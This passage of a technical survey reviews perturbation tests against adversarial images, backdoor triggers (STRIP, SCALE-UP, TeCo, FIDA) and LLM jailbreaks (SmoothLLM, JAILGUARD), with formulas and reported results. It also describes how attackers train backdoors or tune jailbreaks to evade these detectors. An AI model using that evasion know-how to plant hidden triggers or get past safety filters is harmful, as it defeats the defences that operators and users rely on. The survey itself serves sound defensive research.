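The same numbers can correct the label. The corrected class is the one with the largest excess over its threshold,

$$G(x) = \arg\max_{z}\,\{\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\},$$

where the predicted class counts as having an excess of zero. If no rival reaches its threshold, the image keeps its label.

Suppose a classifier sorts images into cat, dog and fox, and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier returns "dog". The altered image's logits are 9 for dog, 5 for cat and −1 for fox. Over many noisy copies of that image, the logits average 7.5 for dog, 6.5 for cat and 0.7 for fox. The means, standard deviations and thresholds in the table are invented.

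| | Cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to dog before noise | −4 | −10 |
| Average gap to dog with noise | −1 | −6.8 |
| Shift | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Mean shift in natural dog images | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation in natural dog images | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Standardized score | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Excess over threshold | 1.0 | −1.1 |

The test flags the image and corrects the label to "cat". The raw shift toward fox was slightly larger, but in this example adding noise to a picture of a dog always produces a large shift toward fox, so this one isn't unusual. Dog still has the highest average logit with noise, so a vote over noisy copies would probably have returned "dog".

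Roth and colleagues choose the thresholds on held-out natural and adversarial images, to catch as many attacks as possible while the whole test flags less than 1% of natural images. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, has 999,000. A tester who instead allowed 1% for each pair separately could flag up to 9% of natural CIFAR-10 images, because each image has nine chances to exceed a threshold. Reading thresholds from a table of the normal distribution wouldn't work either, because the standard deviation includes variation between single draws of noise, most of which disappears when the tester averages over copies.

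The original version uses uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, with 256 draws for each combination of noise type and strength, and takes a majority vote over the combinations. Using only the best combination and fewer draws made the test about ten times faster without a large drop in performance. For CLIP, noise strength needs particular care because *Beyond False Stability* found that weak noise moved adversarial images slightly less than clean ones.

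Roth and colleagues reported the following results in 2019, for the PGD attack they had used to calibrate the test.

| Network | Data | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| Seven-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| Four-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.8% | 99.8% |

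Varying the number of attack steps between 10 and 1,000 had little effect on the detection rate, but changing the type of attack had more. With the seven-layer network, the test detected 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner images at a false positive rate of 4.8%, without being calibrated for that attack. Roth and colleagues had raised the permitted false positive rate to 5% for this experiment, which explains part of the increase in false positives. When the attacker knew about the test and optimized the image over noisy copies, the detection rate for the wide ResNet fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%.

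Correction also worked well against the attack used for calibration. It raised the wide ResNet's accuracy on PGD images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. These figures come from a refined correction step, in which Roth and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each predicted class on PGD images. Each regression uses all the standardized scores to pick the new label. On Carlini–Wagner images, the seven-layer network's corrected accuracy was 77.9%.

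Feature squeezing caught 55% of the iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate just under 5%, a far smaller share than the log-odds test caught on the same kind of attack. But the two experiments used different networks, and the attack on feature squeezing changed each color value by at most 0.008, about a quarter of the 8/255 that Roth and colleagues allowed in testing the log-odds method. The log-odds test catches fewer attacks as they get weaker, so it might also have done worse under the smaller limit. The 55% is also imprecise, since Xu and colleagues attacked only 100 images with each method and used about half of them to set up the detector. On Carlini–Wagner attacks, feature squeezing caught more than the log-odds test, 100% compared with 91.6%.

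### Comparing gradient directions

The log-odds test runs the model hundreds of times for each image. In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2021), Wu, Arora and colleagues wanted a test that needs only one random perturbation, and they compute gradients to get more information from it. For a chosen class, they change the image by one small gradient step, as an attacker would, and record the direction in which the model's internal representation moves.

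The detector does this for three images: the incoming image, a copy with at most three randomly altered pixels, and the most similar clean image in a reference collection that has the same predicted label. If the incoming image is ordinary, the three directions should be similar, because all three images lie in the same surroundings. An adversarial image of a cat that the model labels "dog" lies in different surroundings from a real dog image, and its direction also changes more when a few pixels change. The detector measures the angle between each pair of directions for the four most probable classes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses these twelve angles to classify the image as ordinary or adversarial.

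Averaged over five attacks, the area under the ROC curve was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. In a test with one-step gradient attacks, using five random perturbations instead of one raised the area by only 0.001 or 0.002. Using one perturbation reduces computation less than it might seem to, since each image requires twelve gradient calculations and a search through the reference collection. The operator also needs full access to the model.

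Wu and colleagues compare their detector with a simple noise test, which had an area under the curve of only 0.50 to 0.69 for one ImageNet network. They restricted that test to a single draw of noise, so the comparison is weak evidence about tests that average over many draws. Their own detector had an area of between 0.53 and 0.64, not far above chance, against an attacker who knew the method and optimized the image to keep the directions similar.

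### Requiring stability and a nearby boundary

An attacker can defeat a test for instability by making the adversarial image stable. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a second condition, which an image should fail if its label is too hard to change.

An image must meet two conditions to pass the test. First, its class probabilities must change little when the tester adds Gaussian noise. Second, an attack on the image must succeed quickly. The tester runs PGD on it twice, once toward a randomly chosen class and once toward any class other than the current one, and counts the gradient steps until the label changes. The test rejects the image if any of the three measurements exceeds its own threshold.

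Natural images meet both conditions because, in high-dimensional space, the nearest boundary is close but almost no random direction leads to it. Noise therefore rarely changes their label, while an attack can change it in a few steps. An attack that stops just past a boundary produces an image that fails the first condition, because noise easily pushes it back. The attacker can instead look for an image that keeps its wrong label in many noisy copies, but this tends to push the image deep into the wrong region. The image then fails the second condition, because a new attack needs many steps to move it out, which is why resistance to attack is suspicious.

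Yu and colleagues observed this in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-101 network. When the attack was not designed to evade the test, the reaction to noise separated adversarial from natural images perfectly. When the attack also minimized the reaction to noise, the two groups began to overlap after about 100 attack steps, and the number of steps needed to reach a random class started to rise at about the same point. After 400 attack steps, the 30th-to-70th percentile ranges of that number hardly overlapped for adversarial and natural images.

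The experiment tests only one way of optimizing the attack, so it doesn't prove that the conditions exclude each other, and the flat-boundary formula suggests that they don't. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an image half a unit from the boundary keeps its label in practically every noisy copy, yet an attack needs to move it only a short distance to change the label. Natural images are often in such positions, so an adversarial image could in principle be in one too, but it was unclear whether an attacker could find it. In the hardest case that Yu and colleagues tried on ImageNet, with an attacker who optimized for all the conditions at once, the test still caught 49% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later broke both this test and the log-odds test.

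The test did well against subtle attacks when the attacker did not know about it. With a limit of 0.03 on the change to each color value, it caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini–Wagner images at a false positive rate of 5%. With a limit of 0.1, which often distorts the picture visibly, the detection rates were 89.6% and 57.0%.

The second condition is slow to check. Testing a natural ImageNet photograph took about 5 seconds, and the noise condition took 0.07 seconds of that. Most of the rest went to the attack toward any other class, which may run for up to 1,000 steps. This part of the test caught almost none of the attacks aimed at a particular class, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it matters for detecting attacks that accept any wrong class.

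They also advise against using the test where natural images do not meet both conditions, as with CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise of only $\sigma = 0.01$, a tenth of what the ImageNet network tolerated. CIFAR-10 images also have far fewer dimensions, so they lie comparatively farther from the boundaries. A tester can check both conditions before deployment using only ordinary images, by adding noise to them and counting the steps an attack on them takes.

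## Testing an input for a backdoor trigger by blending

In Yu and colleagues' test, a label that is too hard to change is one of two warning signs, and usually the main one when the input carries a backdoor trigger. Such an input can keep its label even after a tester covers the image with something else. STRIP, a test by Gao and colleagues, checks for this by blending the incoming image with other pictures.

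STRIP stands for "strong intentional perturbation". The strength matters because mild noise doesn't change the label of many ordinary images, so clean and triggered images differed only in degree in the backdoor smoothing study. Blending in a second picture should affect the output for almost any ordinary image, because the result shows two things. If the network keeps giving the same answer with high confidence whichever picture is blended in, the incoming image is suspicious.

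### How STRIP works

The tester needs the network's class probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the correct label of any image.

1. Draw $N$ clean images at random.
2. Blend each one with the incoming image by adding their weighted pixel values, so that both pictures show through.
3. Run the network on the blends and record the class probabilities.
4. Calculate the entropy of each blend's probabilities and average the $N$ results.
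5. Flag the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

If $p_{n,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ for blend $n$, the score is

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{k} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}\Big).$$

Gao and colleagues usually use 100 blends. To find a smaller number that is still enough, they suggest raising $N$, the number of blends, until the spread of clean images' scores stops changing much. This requires no triggered images.

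Suppose a network sorts pictures into cat, dog and fox, and an attacker has trained it to label any picture with a certain sticker "dog". A tester checks a clean photograph of a cat and the same photograph with the sticker, using four blends to keep the arithmetic short.

| Picture blended in | Output for the clean photo | Entropy (bits) | Output for the photo with the sticker | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
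| Dog | 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.97 | 99% dog, 1% cat | 0.08 |
| Fox | 30% cat, 70% fox | 0.88 | 99% dog, 1% fox | 0.08 |
| Another cat | 95% cat, 5% dog | 0.29 | 99% dog, 1% cat | 0.08 |
| Another dog | 40% cat, 60% dog | 0.97 | 99% dog, 1% cat | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.78 | | 0.08 |

Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.28 bits for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. With that threshold, the test passes the clean photo and flags the one with the sticker. The blend with another cat has low entropy even for the clean photo, which is one reason to average over many blends.

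### Average entropy and vote entropy

Gao and colleagues describe their score as the randomness of the predicted classes, and they illustrate it by counting the labels predicted for 1,000 blends. But their formula computes the average per-copy entropy, not the vote entropy. The choice between the two can change whether an input is flagged, as two more cases with the same cat photograph show.

| Photo | Labels of the four blends | Confidence in each label | Average entropy | Vote entropy |
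|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with an overconfident network | cat, fox, cat, dog | 99% | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| With a sticker that works weakly | dog, dog, dog, dog | 70% | 0.88 | 0 |

With the overconfident network, the clean photo gets the same score as the triggered photo in the first table, so STRIP raises a false alarm even though the labels vary across blends, as they should for a clean photo. The weak sticker determines the label of every blend, but STRIP fails to flag the photo because the network's confidence is never very high. A test based on vote entropy would classify both photos correctly.

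A tester could also average the probabilities first and then calculate the entropy of the result, $\bar p$. This pooled entropy equals STRIP's score plus a term for disagreement:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each blend's probabilities and the pooled ones. STRIP leaves this term out, so a version that uses pooled probabilities is a different test and needs a different threshold.

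STRIP's formula works when a network's predictions are uncertain for blends of ordinary pictures and very confident for blends that contain its trigger. The uncertainty for ordinary blends depends on the network and the data. Clean images scored about 1 bit on average on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.2 bits on handwritten digits, which leaves much less room for a threshold below the clean scores.

### Threshold and error rates

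A defender usually has no triggered images, so Gao and colleagues set the threshold using clean images alone. They assume that the clean scores follow a normal distribution and choose the threshold so that the share of clean scores below it equals the desired false positive rate. For one CIFAR-10 network, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is therefore about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, close to the 0.28 they report. The assumption fails far out in the tail because entropy cannot be negative. With the square trigger on handwritten digits, a false positive rate of 0.05% would have required a threshold below zero, which no input could fall under.

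The table gives the results at a false positive rate of 1%, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each case.

| Data | Trigger | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits | Large heart | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0.38 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0.081 | 0% |

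Gao and colleagues write that the share of misses was always below 1% at a 1% false positive rate, but the share they report for the square is not below 1%. On CIFAR-10, the scores of clean and triggered images were far apart. With the small pattern, the lowest score among clean images was 0.029 bits, and the highest among triggered images was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

The test also worked on several variations of the fixed trigger. When the pattern was 90% transparent and almost invisible, STRIP missed 0.10% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It completely separated triggered and clean images when the trigger was a faint cartoon cat covering the whole image. Neural Cleanse has difficulty finding such large triggers. With ten triggers in one network, each leading to a different class, the highest miss rate was 0.1%.

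In a smaller network with about 70% accuracy, most of the triggered images that STRIP missed did not produce the attacker's class, so those misses matter less.

### Text and sound

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended STRIP to text and sound in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, calling the result STRIP-ViTA. They found that the pictures blended into an image need not come from the same dataset as that image. They made no errors when they checked CIFAR-10 photographs by blending them with traffic signs, or traffic signs by blending them with CIFAR-10 photographs. For sound, they added another recording to the incoming one.

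Texts cannot be blended this way, so STRIP-ViTA replaces a random 70% of the words with words from another text. It chooses replacements with high TF-IDF scores, which means they are frequent in that text but rare in others, because such words should affect the classification most. With only two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, many replacement texts support the input's existing label. Drawing replacements only from the opposite class cut the share of missed triggers from 10.3% to 2.05%, at a false positive rate of 3%.

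The miss rates rise steeply when the tester allows fewer false alarms. The recurrent and convolutional networks in the table are two common designs.

| Task and network | Missed at 3% false positives | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, recurrent | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
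| Spoken digits, convolutional | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |

The film-review figures are for replacements from the opposite class. The 5.30% for spoken digits falls to 3.55% after excluding recordings in which the trigger failed.

Each trigger in the text experiments consisted of seven or ten unusual words scattered through the input. If each word has a 70% chance of being replaced, about two words of a seven-word trigger remain on average, and all seven disappear from only 8% of the copies. A one-word trigger would disappear from 70% of them. The model would respond to those copies as it does to copies of an ordinary text, so the figures in the table may not apply to short triggers.

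### Three assumptions about the trigger

STRIP depends on the trigger surviving the blending, working on any input, and dominating the other features. An attacker would normally want these properties too, and Gao, Kim and colleagues argue that this makes stronger backdoors easier to detect. They also tested a weaker backdoor in a publicly available network. Its trigger, a white square of four pixels, worked 97.44% of the time instead of nearly always. STRIP-ViTA missed 7.30% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 3%, although it had missed none with their own image triggers.

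A trigger need not work on every input. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger worked on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes but mostly failed on the rest, including ships (19.7%) and trucks (12.4%). The entropies of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions, but a defender with no triggered examples could not tell where to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against this kind of backdoor.

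In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) gave every image its own trigger. A second network generates the trigger from the image, and the classifier learns to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 99.32% of images with their own trigger. When an image carried another image's trigger, the classifier returned the correct label 88.16% of the time. Blending changes the content of the image, so the trigger no longer matches it and the attack stops working. In Nguyen and Tran's plots, the backdoored model's entropies covered a similar range to those of a clean model.

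*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) later reported even worse results for STRIP. For one CIFAR-10 network under this attack, STRIP's area under the ROC curve was 0.283, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because STRIP flags inputs with low entropy and the triggered images had higher entropy than the clean ones. The area was between 0.249 and 0.430 for nine of ten combinations of dataset and network. For the tenth, a transformer network on ImageNet images, it was 0.944, and Liu and colleagues conclude that STRIP's performance depends partly on the network.

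One possible fix is to flag unusually high scores too. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, a public implementation of STRIP, records the lowest and highest entropy among clean images and uses them as thresholds. This could catch some triggers that blending disrupts, but it differs from the test that Gao and colleagues evaluated, so results labeled "STRIP" are not always comparable.

Changing the perturbation may be a better way to fix the test. Nguyen and Tran also heavily smoothed their CIFAR-10 images, which cut accuracy on clean images from 94.65% to 35.24%, but the attack still worked on 99.67% of triggered images. A test based on smoothing might therefore detect this trigger, even though blending easily disrupts it.

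But this stability disappeared when Nguyen and Tran made the attacker's class depend on the image. Their trigger made the network label each image as the class after its true one in the list, so the network still had to recognize the original content. After the same smoothing, the attack succeeded on 35.29% of triggered images, close to the 34.76% accuracy on clean ones. Triggered images would therefore not stand out in a test of how well the output holds up under smoothing.

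### Tests that use other perturbations

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image instead of blending it. The test makes five copies of the image, multiplying the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and capping the results at 1. Anything brighter than a third of the maximum becomes fully bright in the first copy, so most photographs quickly lose their detail. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, or $1 - \kappa(x)$ in the notation used earlier for label changes. An image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8. The test flags images that score above a threshold. It needs only labels, so it works where STRIP cannot. Some classes are naturally stable under brightening, and a second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this with 100 clean images per class, but the correction raised the average area under the curve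 on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933.

Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps the attacker's label at every multiplier if the network behaves like a certain simple kind of regression and the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison far fewer images, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. When only 0.4% of the training images were poisoned, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time, but the area under the curve was still above 0.95 for the images on which it worked.

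Liu and colleagues' TeCo test compares the effects of many perturbations. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five increasing strengths. For each kind, it records the lowest strength that changes the label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. An ordinary image's label tends to change at similar strengths across corruptions, whereas a trigger may stop working at the lowest strength of one corruption but still work at the highest strength of another.

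For example, suppose a tester uses five corruptions. A clean image loses its label at strengths 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered image loses its label at 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.45. A threshold of 1 on the standard deviation separates the two images. The average strengths, 3 and 4, would separate them much less well. The speech test STEP, which also scores both reactions, uses a similar idea.

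TeCo also needs only labels, and it needs no clean images if the tester accepts a fixed threshold. However, with the threshold set to 1 for every attack and dataset, accuracy averaged about 79%. The test may also have to run the model 75 times for one image.

The table gives the area under the curve for four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. The studies that introduced SCALE-UP and TeCo each ran STRIP for comparison.

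| Trigger | STRIP in the SCALE-UP study | SCALE-UP | STRIP in the TeCo study | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.790 | 0.911 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.395 | 0.915 |
| Invisible pattern that varies with the image | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.364 | 0.868 |
| Nguyen and Tran's trigger | not reported | not reported | 0.283 | 0.905 |

STRIP's results on a fixed patch differ so much between the two studies that comparing SCALE-UP with TeCo across them would mean little. But in both studies, STRIP did no better than chance on warped images and on invisible patterns, while each study's newer test still worked. TeCo is not reliably better than STRIP on simple triggers. With a different CIFAR-10 network, its area for the fixed patch was 0.682, against 0.736 for STRIP.

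SCALE-UP also reportedly failed on a backdoor that the attacker builds into the network's structure. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports very similar SCALE-UP scores for 20 images with and without the trigger. Twenty images from one class are weak evidence, but they suggest that not every backdoor is stable under brightening.

*IBD-PSC* (2024) amplifies some of the parameters in a network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. The network's confidence in its answer then stays much more uniform for triggered images than for clean ones. The method was tested against thirteen attacks. It is not strictly a perturbation test, because it alters the model instead of the input. It also requires access to the model's parameters.

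For text, *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced random editing with a word-based perturbation built to affect the output much more for clean texts than for triggered ones. In experiments on sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection, it worked better than earlier methods of this kind and took much less computation. *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (2022) described an attack aimed at models that use RAP.

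STRIP-ViTA and RAP both protect classifiers. A trigger test for a chatbot would have to compare whole answers, as JAILGUARD does for jailbreaks. It would also have to account for some ordinary prompts getting much the same answer however a tester edits them.

### When the attacker trains the model to pass

A backdoor attacker may control the model's training and so can change how the model reacts to perturbation, whereas someone attacking an image detector can change only the image. The backdoor only has to work on the exact inputs the attacker submits, so the attacker can train the network to answer differently on blended, brightened or noisy copies of them.

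Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against a CIFAR-10 network trained to give uncertain predictions on blends that contain the trigger. The attack still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. They argue that the backdoor can still be detected from the entropies of clean images, which no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes.

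This is a sound reason to distrust that particular network and reject it, but an operator still cannot tell which inputs carry the trigger. The reply also relies on a side effect of one fairly crude training method, which a more careful attacker might avoid.

Guo and colleagues similarly tried to evade SCALE-UP by training the network not to give the attacker's class for brightened triggered images. The area under the curve fell to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. But small amounts of random noise greatly reduced the new backdoor's success rate, though they had little effect on the original backdoor. A defender could therefore disable the attack without having to detect it, by adding noise to every input. Guo and colleagues suggest that the extra training stops the network from generalizing across triggered images.

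The main argument in TeCo's defense is that evading it makes a backdoor less effective. Liu and colleagues trained backdoors to react to corruption in the same way on clean and triggered images. With a fixed patch, this lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.911 to between 0.576 and 0.675, depending on how much weight the training gave to evasion, but it also lowered the attack success rate from 95% to between 30% and 74%.

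The attack with the invisible trigger gave up much less to evade detection. At one setting the area fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack success rate fell only from 97.2% to 91.7% and the accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 89.8%. An attacker might well accept those losses. Liu and colleagues point out that the same setting did not evade detection on two other datasets, where the area stayed at about 0.91. How much an attacker must give up therefore varies with the trigger and the data, and a defender cannot count on it being a lot.

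Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, designed their attack to make a model's output for triggered inputs unstable. They attacked a face encoder, a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers that other programs use to estimate age, emotion or race. The trigger is a natural-looking feature, such as thicker eyebrows or glasses. During training, they pushed the encoder's output for a triggered face away from its output for the same face with noise added, so that the output for the triggered face was no longer unusually stable.

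SymND, a defense for face encoders that checks for stability under noise, cut the attack's success rate from 99.65% to 1.20% when the attack did not use instability training. With that training, the success rate was 99.82% both before and after the defense. STRIP also failed, because the entropies of clean and triggered faces overlapped completely.

In most of the experiments, the attack's success rates before and after the defenses were identical to two decimal places. This is odd because if triggered and clean faces have the same scores, a test that flags 1% of clean faces should also flag about 1% of triggered ones. The defenses' thresholds may have been so strict that they flagged almost nothing. The overlap in entropy is better evidence that the attack works than the exact success rates are.

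The attack also leaves traces under other perturbations. Chen and colleagues trained against Gaussian noise and then tried several kinds of image damage. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and Poisson noise, which imitates camera sensor grain, mainly reduced accuracy on clean faces and left the attack fairly stable. A tester who used either kind of noise might notice this excess stability, which the attack was meant to hide, though the attacker could include both kinds in training too. These experiments don't settle whether one backdoor can look ordinary under every perturbation a tester might choose. Chen and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, for example by checking whether the encoder's output changes abruptly between neighboring video frames.

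An unstable trigger is also harder to use in front of a camera. A sticker on a road sign has to work in different light and from different distances, so the attacker needs some of the stability that these tests detect. A trigger made for one exact image, like Nguyen and Tran's, cannot be printed on a sticker. In the face experiments, strong blur and JPEG compression greatly reduced the attack's success. An attacker who can upload a file directly to the model doesn't need a trigger that works across changes in light and distance.

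## Testing a prompt with altered copies

A chatbot answers in free text, so a tester has to choose what counts as a change in the output. The simplest test checks whether the model refuses. Other tests compare the wording of whole answers, the chance of a refusal, or the actions an AI agent tries to take. Unless stated otherwise, the attackers in these experiments did not know about the test.

### Voting over noisy copies

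SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues designed with optimized suffixes in mind, looks at refusals. It works in five steps.

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. Change a share $q$ of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Judge whether each response is jailbroken, meaning that it gives the attacker the harmful content.
5. If more than half of the responses are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the rest.

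The operator can replace characters at scattered positions (a swap), add extra characters (an insertion), or replace one unbroken stretch (a patch). The change can fall anywhere in the prompt because the operator does not know whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

Suppose an attacker's prompt ends in a gibberish suffix and the model refuses eight of ten altered copies. SmoothLLM then returns one of the eight refusals. If a user asks an ordinary question, the model answers all ten copies, and the user receives an answer to a copy with typos in it.

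For GCG attacks, the judge was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and any response without one counted as jailbroken. This judge also counts every answer to an ordinary question as jailbroken, but that does no harm because SmoothLLM returns a majority response either way. The list causes more trouble when the noise is strong, because the model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and the judge counted that reply as a successful attack.

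The table gives attack success rates with ten copies and 5% of the characters changed. Vicuna is an open chatbot built on Llama. The perplexity filter, included for comparison, rejects any prompt that a language model assigns a very low probability.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
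| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM stopped almost all GCG attacks, but so did the filter, which needs no altered copies. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR's fluent prompts, although about half of the attacks that worked on Vicuna and GPT-4 still got through. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, since a second comparison in the same paper gives 3% instead of 0% for GCG on GPT-4. Robey and colleagues called their results state of the art in 2024, but they claim only "improved robustness" in the abstract of the 2025 journal version.

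On another set of harmful requests, GCG originally succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Swapping characters in more than six copies of each prompt brought both rates below 1%. With two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates were 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. A tie counts against the attacker, so with two copies the attack has to work on both copies.

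The noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a benchmark of two-way questions about everyday physics, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps. On OpenBookQA, which has four-way science questions, swaps lowered it from 33.8% to 24.8%, which is about chance. Robey and colleagues call the defended and undefended scores on this benchmark "particularly close", which fits the result for 2% noise (32.2%) but not for 5%.

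### When more copies help

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee for k-unstable suffixes, which by definition stop working exactly when at least $k$ of their characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy disables the attack. Each copy receives its own random changes, so the copies behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands on "attack fails" with probability $\alpha$. The chance that the attack still works in exactly $j$ of the $N$ copies is $\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{N-j}$. The defense succeeds if the attack works in no more than half of them:

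$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}.$$

| Chance that one copy disables the attack | Success with 10 copies | Success with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% | 4.8% |

With more copies, the share in which the attack fails tends to be closer to $\alpha$. This helps the defense if $\alpha$ is well above one half and hurts it if $\alpha$ is well below. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a single altered copy would stop the attack 30% of the time, twice as often as a vote over ten.

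The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many of the random changes hit the suffix. Suppose the prompt has $n$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and the defense picks $t$ positions to swap. The probability that exactly $i$ of these positions lie in the suffix is

$$h_i=\binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{t-i}\Big/\binom{n}{t}.$$

Some of those $i$ characters may not actually change, because a random replacement from an alphabet of $v$ characters is sometimes the same as the original. The probability that at least $k$ of them do change is

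$$b_i=\frac{1}{v^{i}}\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}(v-1)^{j}.$$

Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of $i$ from $k$ to $t$ gives $\alpha=\sum_i h_i b_i$. In this notation, the 2024 version of the paper has $\binom{t}{i}$ in place of $\binom{s}{i}$, which must be an error because the probabilities $h_i$ would then not add up to 1.

For Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which the suffix took up 96. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the corrected formula gives these values of $\alpha$:

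| Changes needed to disable the suffix ($k$) | 5% of characters swapped | 10% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

If a suffix still works after up to seven changes, adding copies will not make 5% noise work, but 10% noise will stop the attack nearly every time. However, the operator does not know $k$, and stronger noise harms ordinary prompts more. The guarantee also assumes that noise never weakens the model's refusals.

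Robey and colleagues tried a stricter vote, which counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if every altered copy jailbreaks the model. In their description, the defense returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. Taken literally, this would give the attacker the harmful answer even though some altered copies had failed to jailbreak the model. They probably mean that the defense returns a refusal if any copy produced one and otherwise answers the unaltered prompt. This variant did as well as the undefended model on an instruction-following benchmark.

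Under the stricter rule, the defense succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^N$, which is 97% for ten copies at $\alpha = 0.3$. Yet this rule lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 47% to 43%. So most of the PAIR prompts that got past the ordinary vote probably worked in practically every altered copy, and changing the voting rule could not have stopped them.

### Measuring how far the answers diverge

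A majority vote discards a single refusal among eight answers, even though that refusal may be the best sign of an attack. JAILGUARD instead flags a prompt if the similarity profiles defined earlier differ enough between any two responses.

Suppose two of three responses are identical and the third has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each. The first response's similarities are 1, 1 and 0.9, which become a profile of 0.345, 0.345 and 0.310. The third response's profile is 0.321, 0.321 and 0.357. The divergence of the first from the third is about 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.02 for text. If the third response were a refusal with a similarity of 0.6 to the others, the divergence would be 0.108 and the test would flag the prompt.

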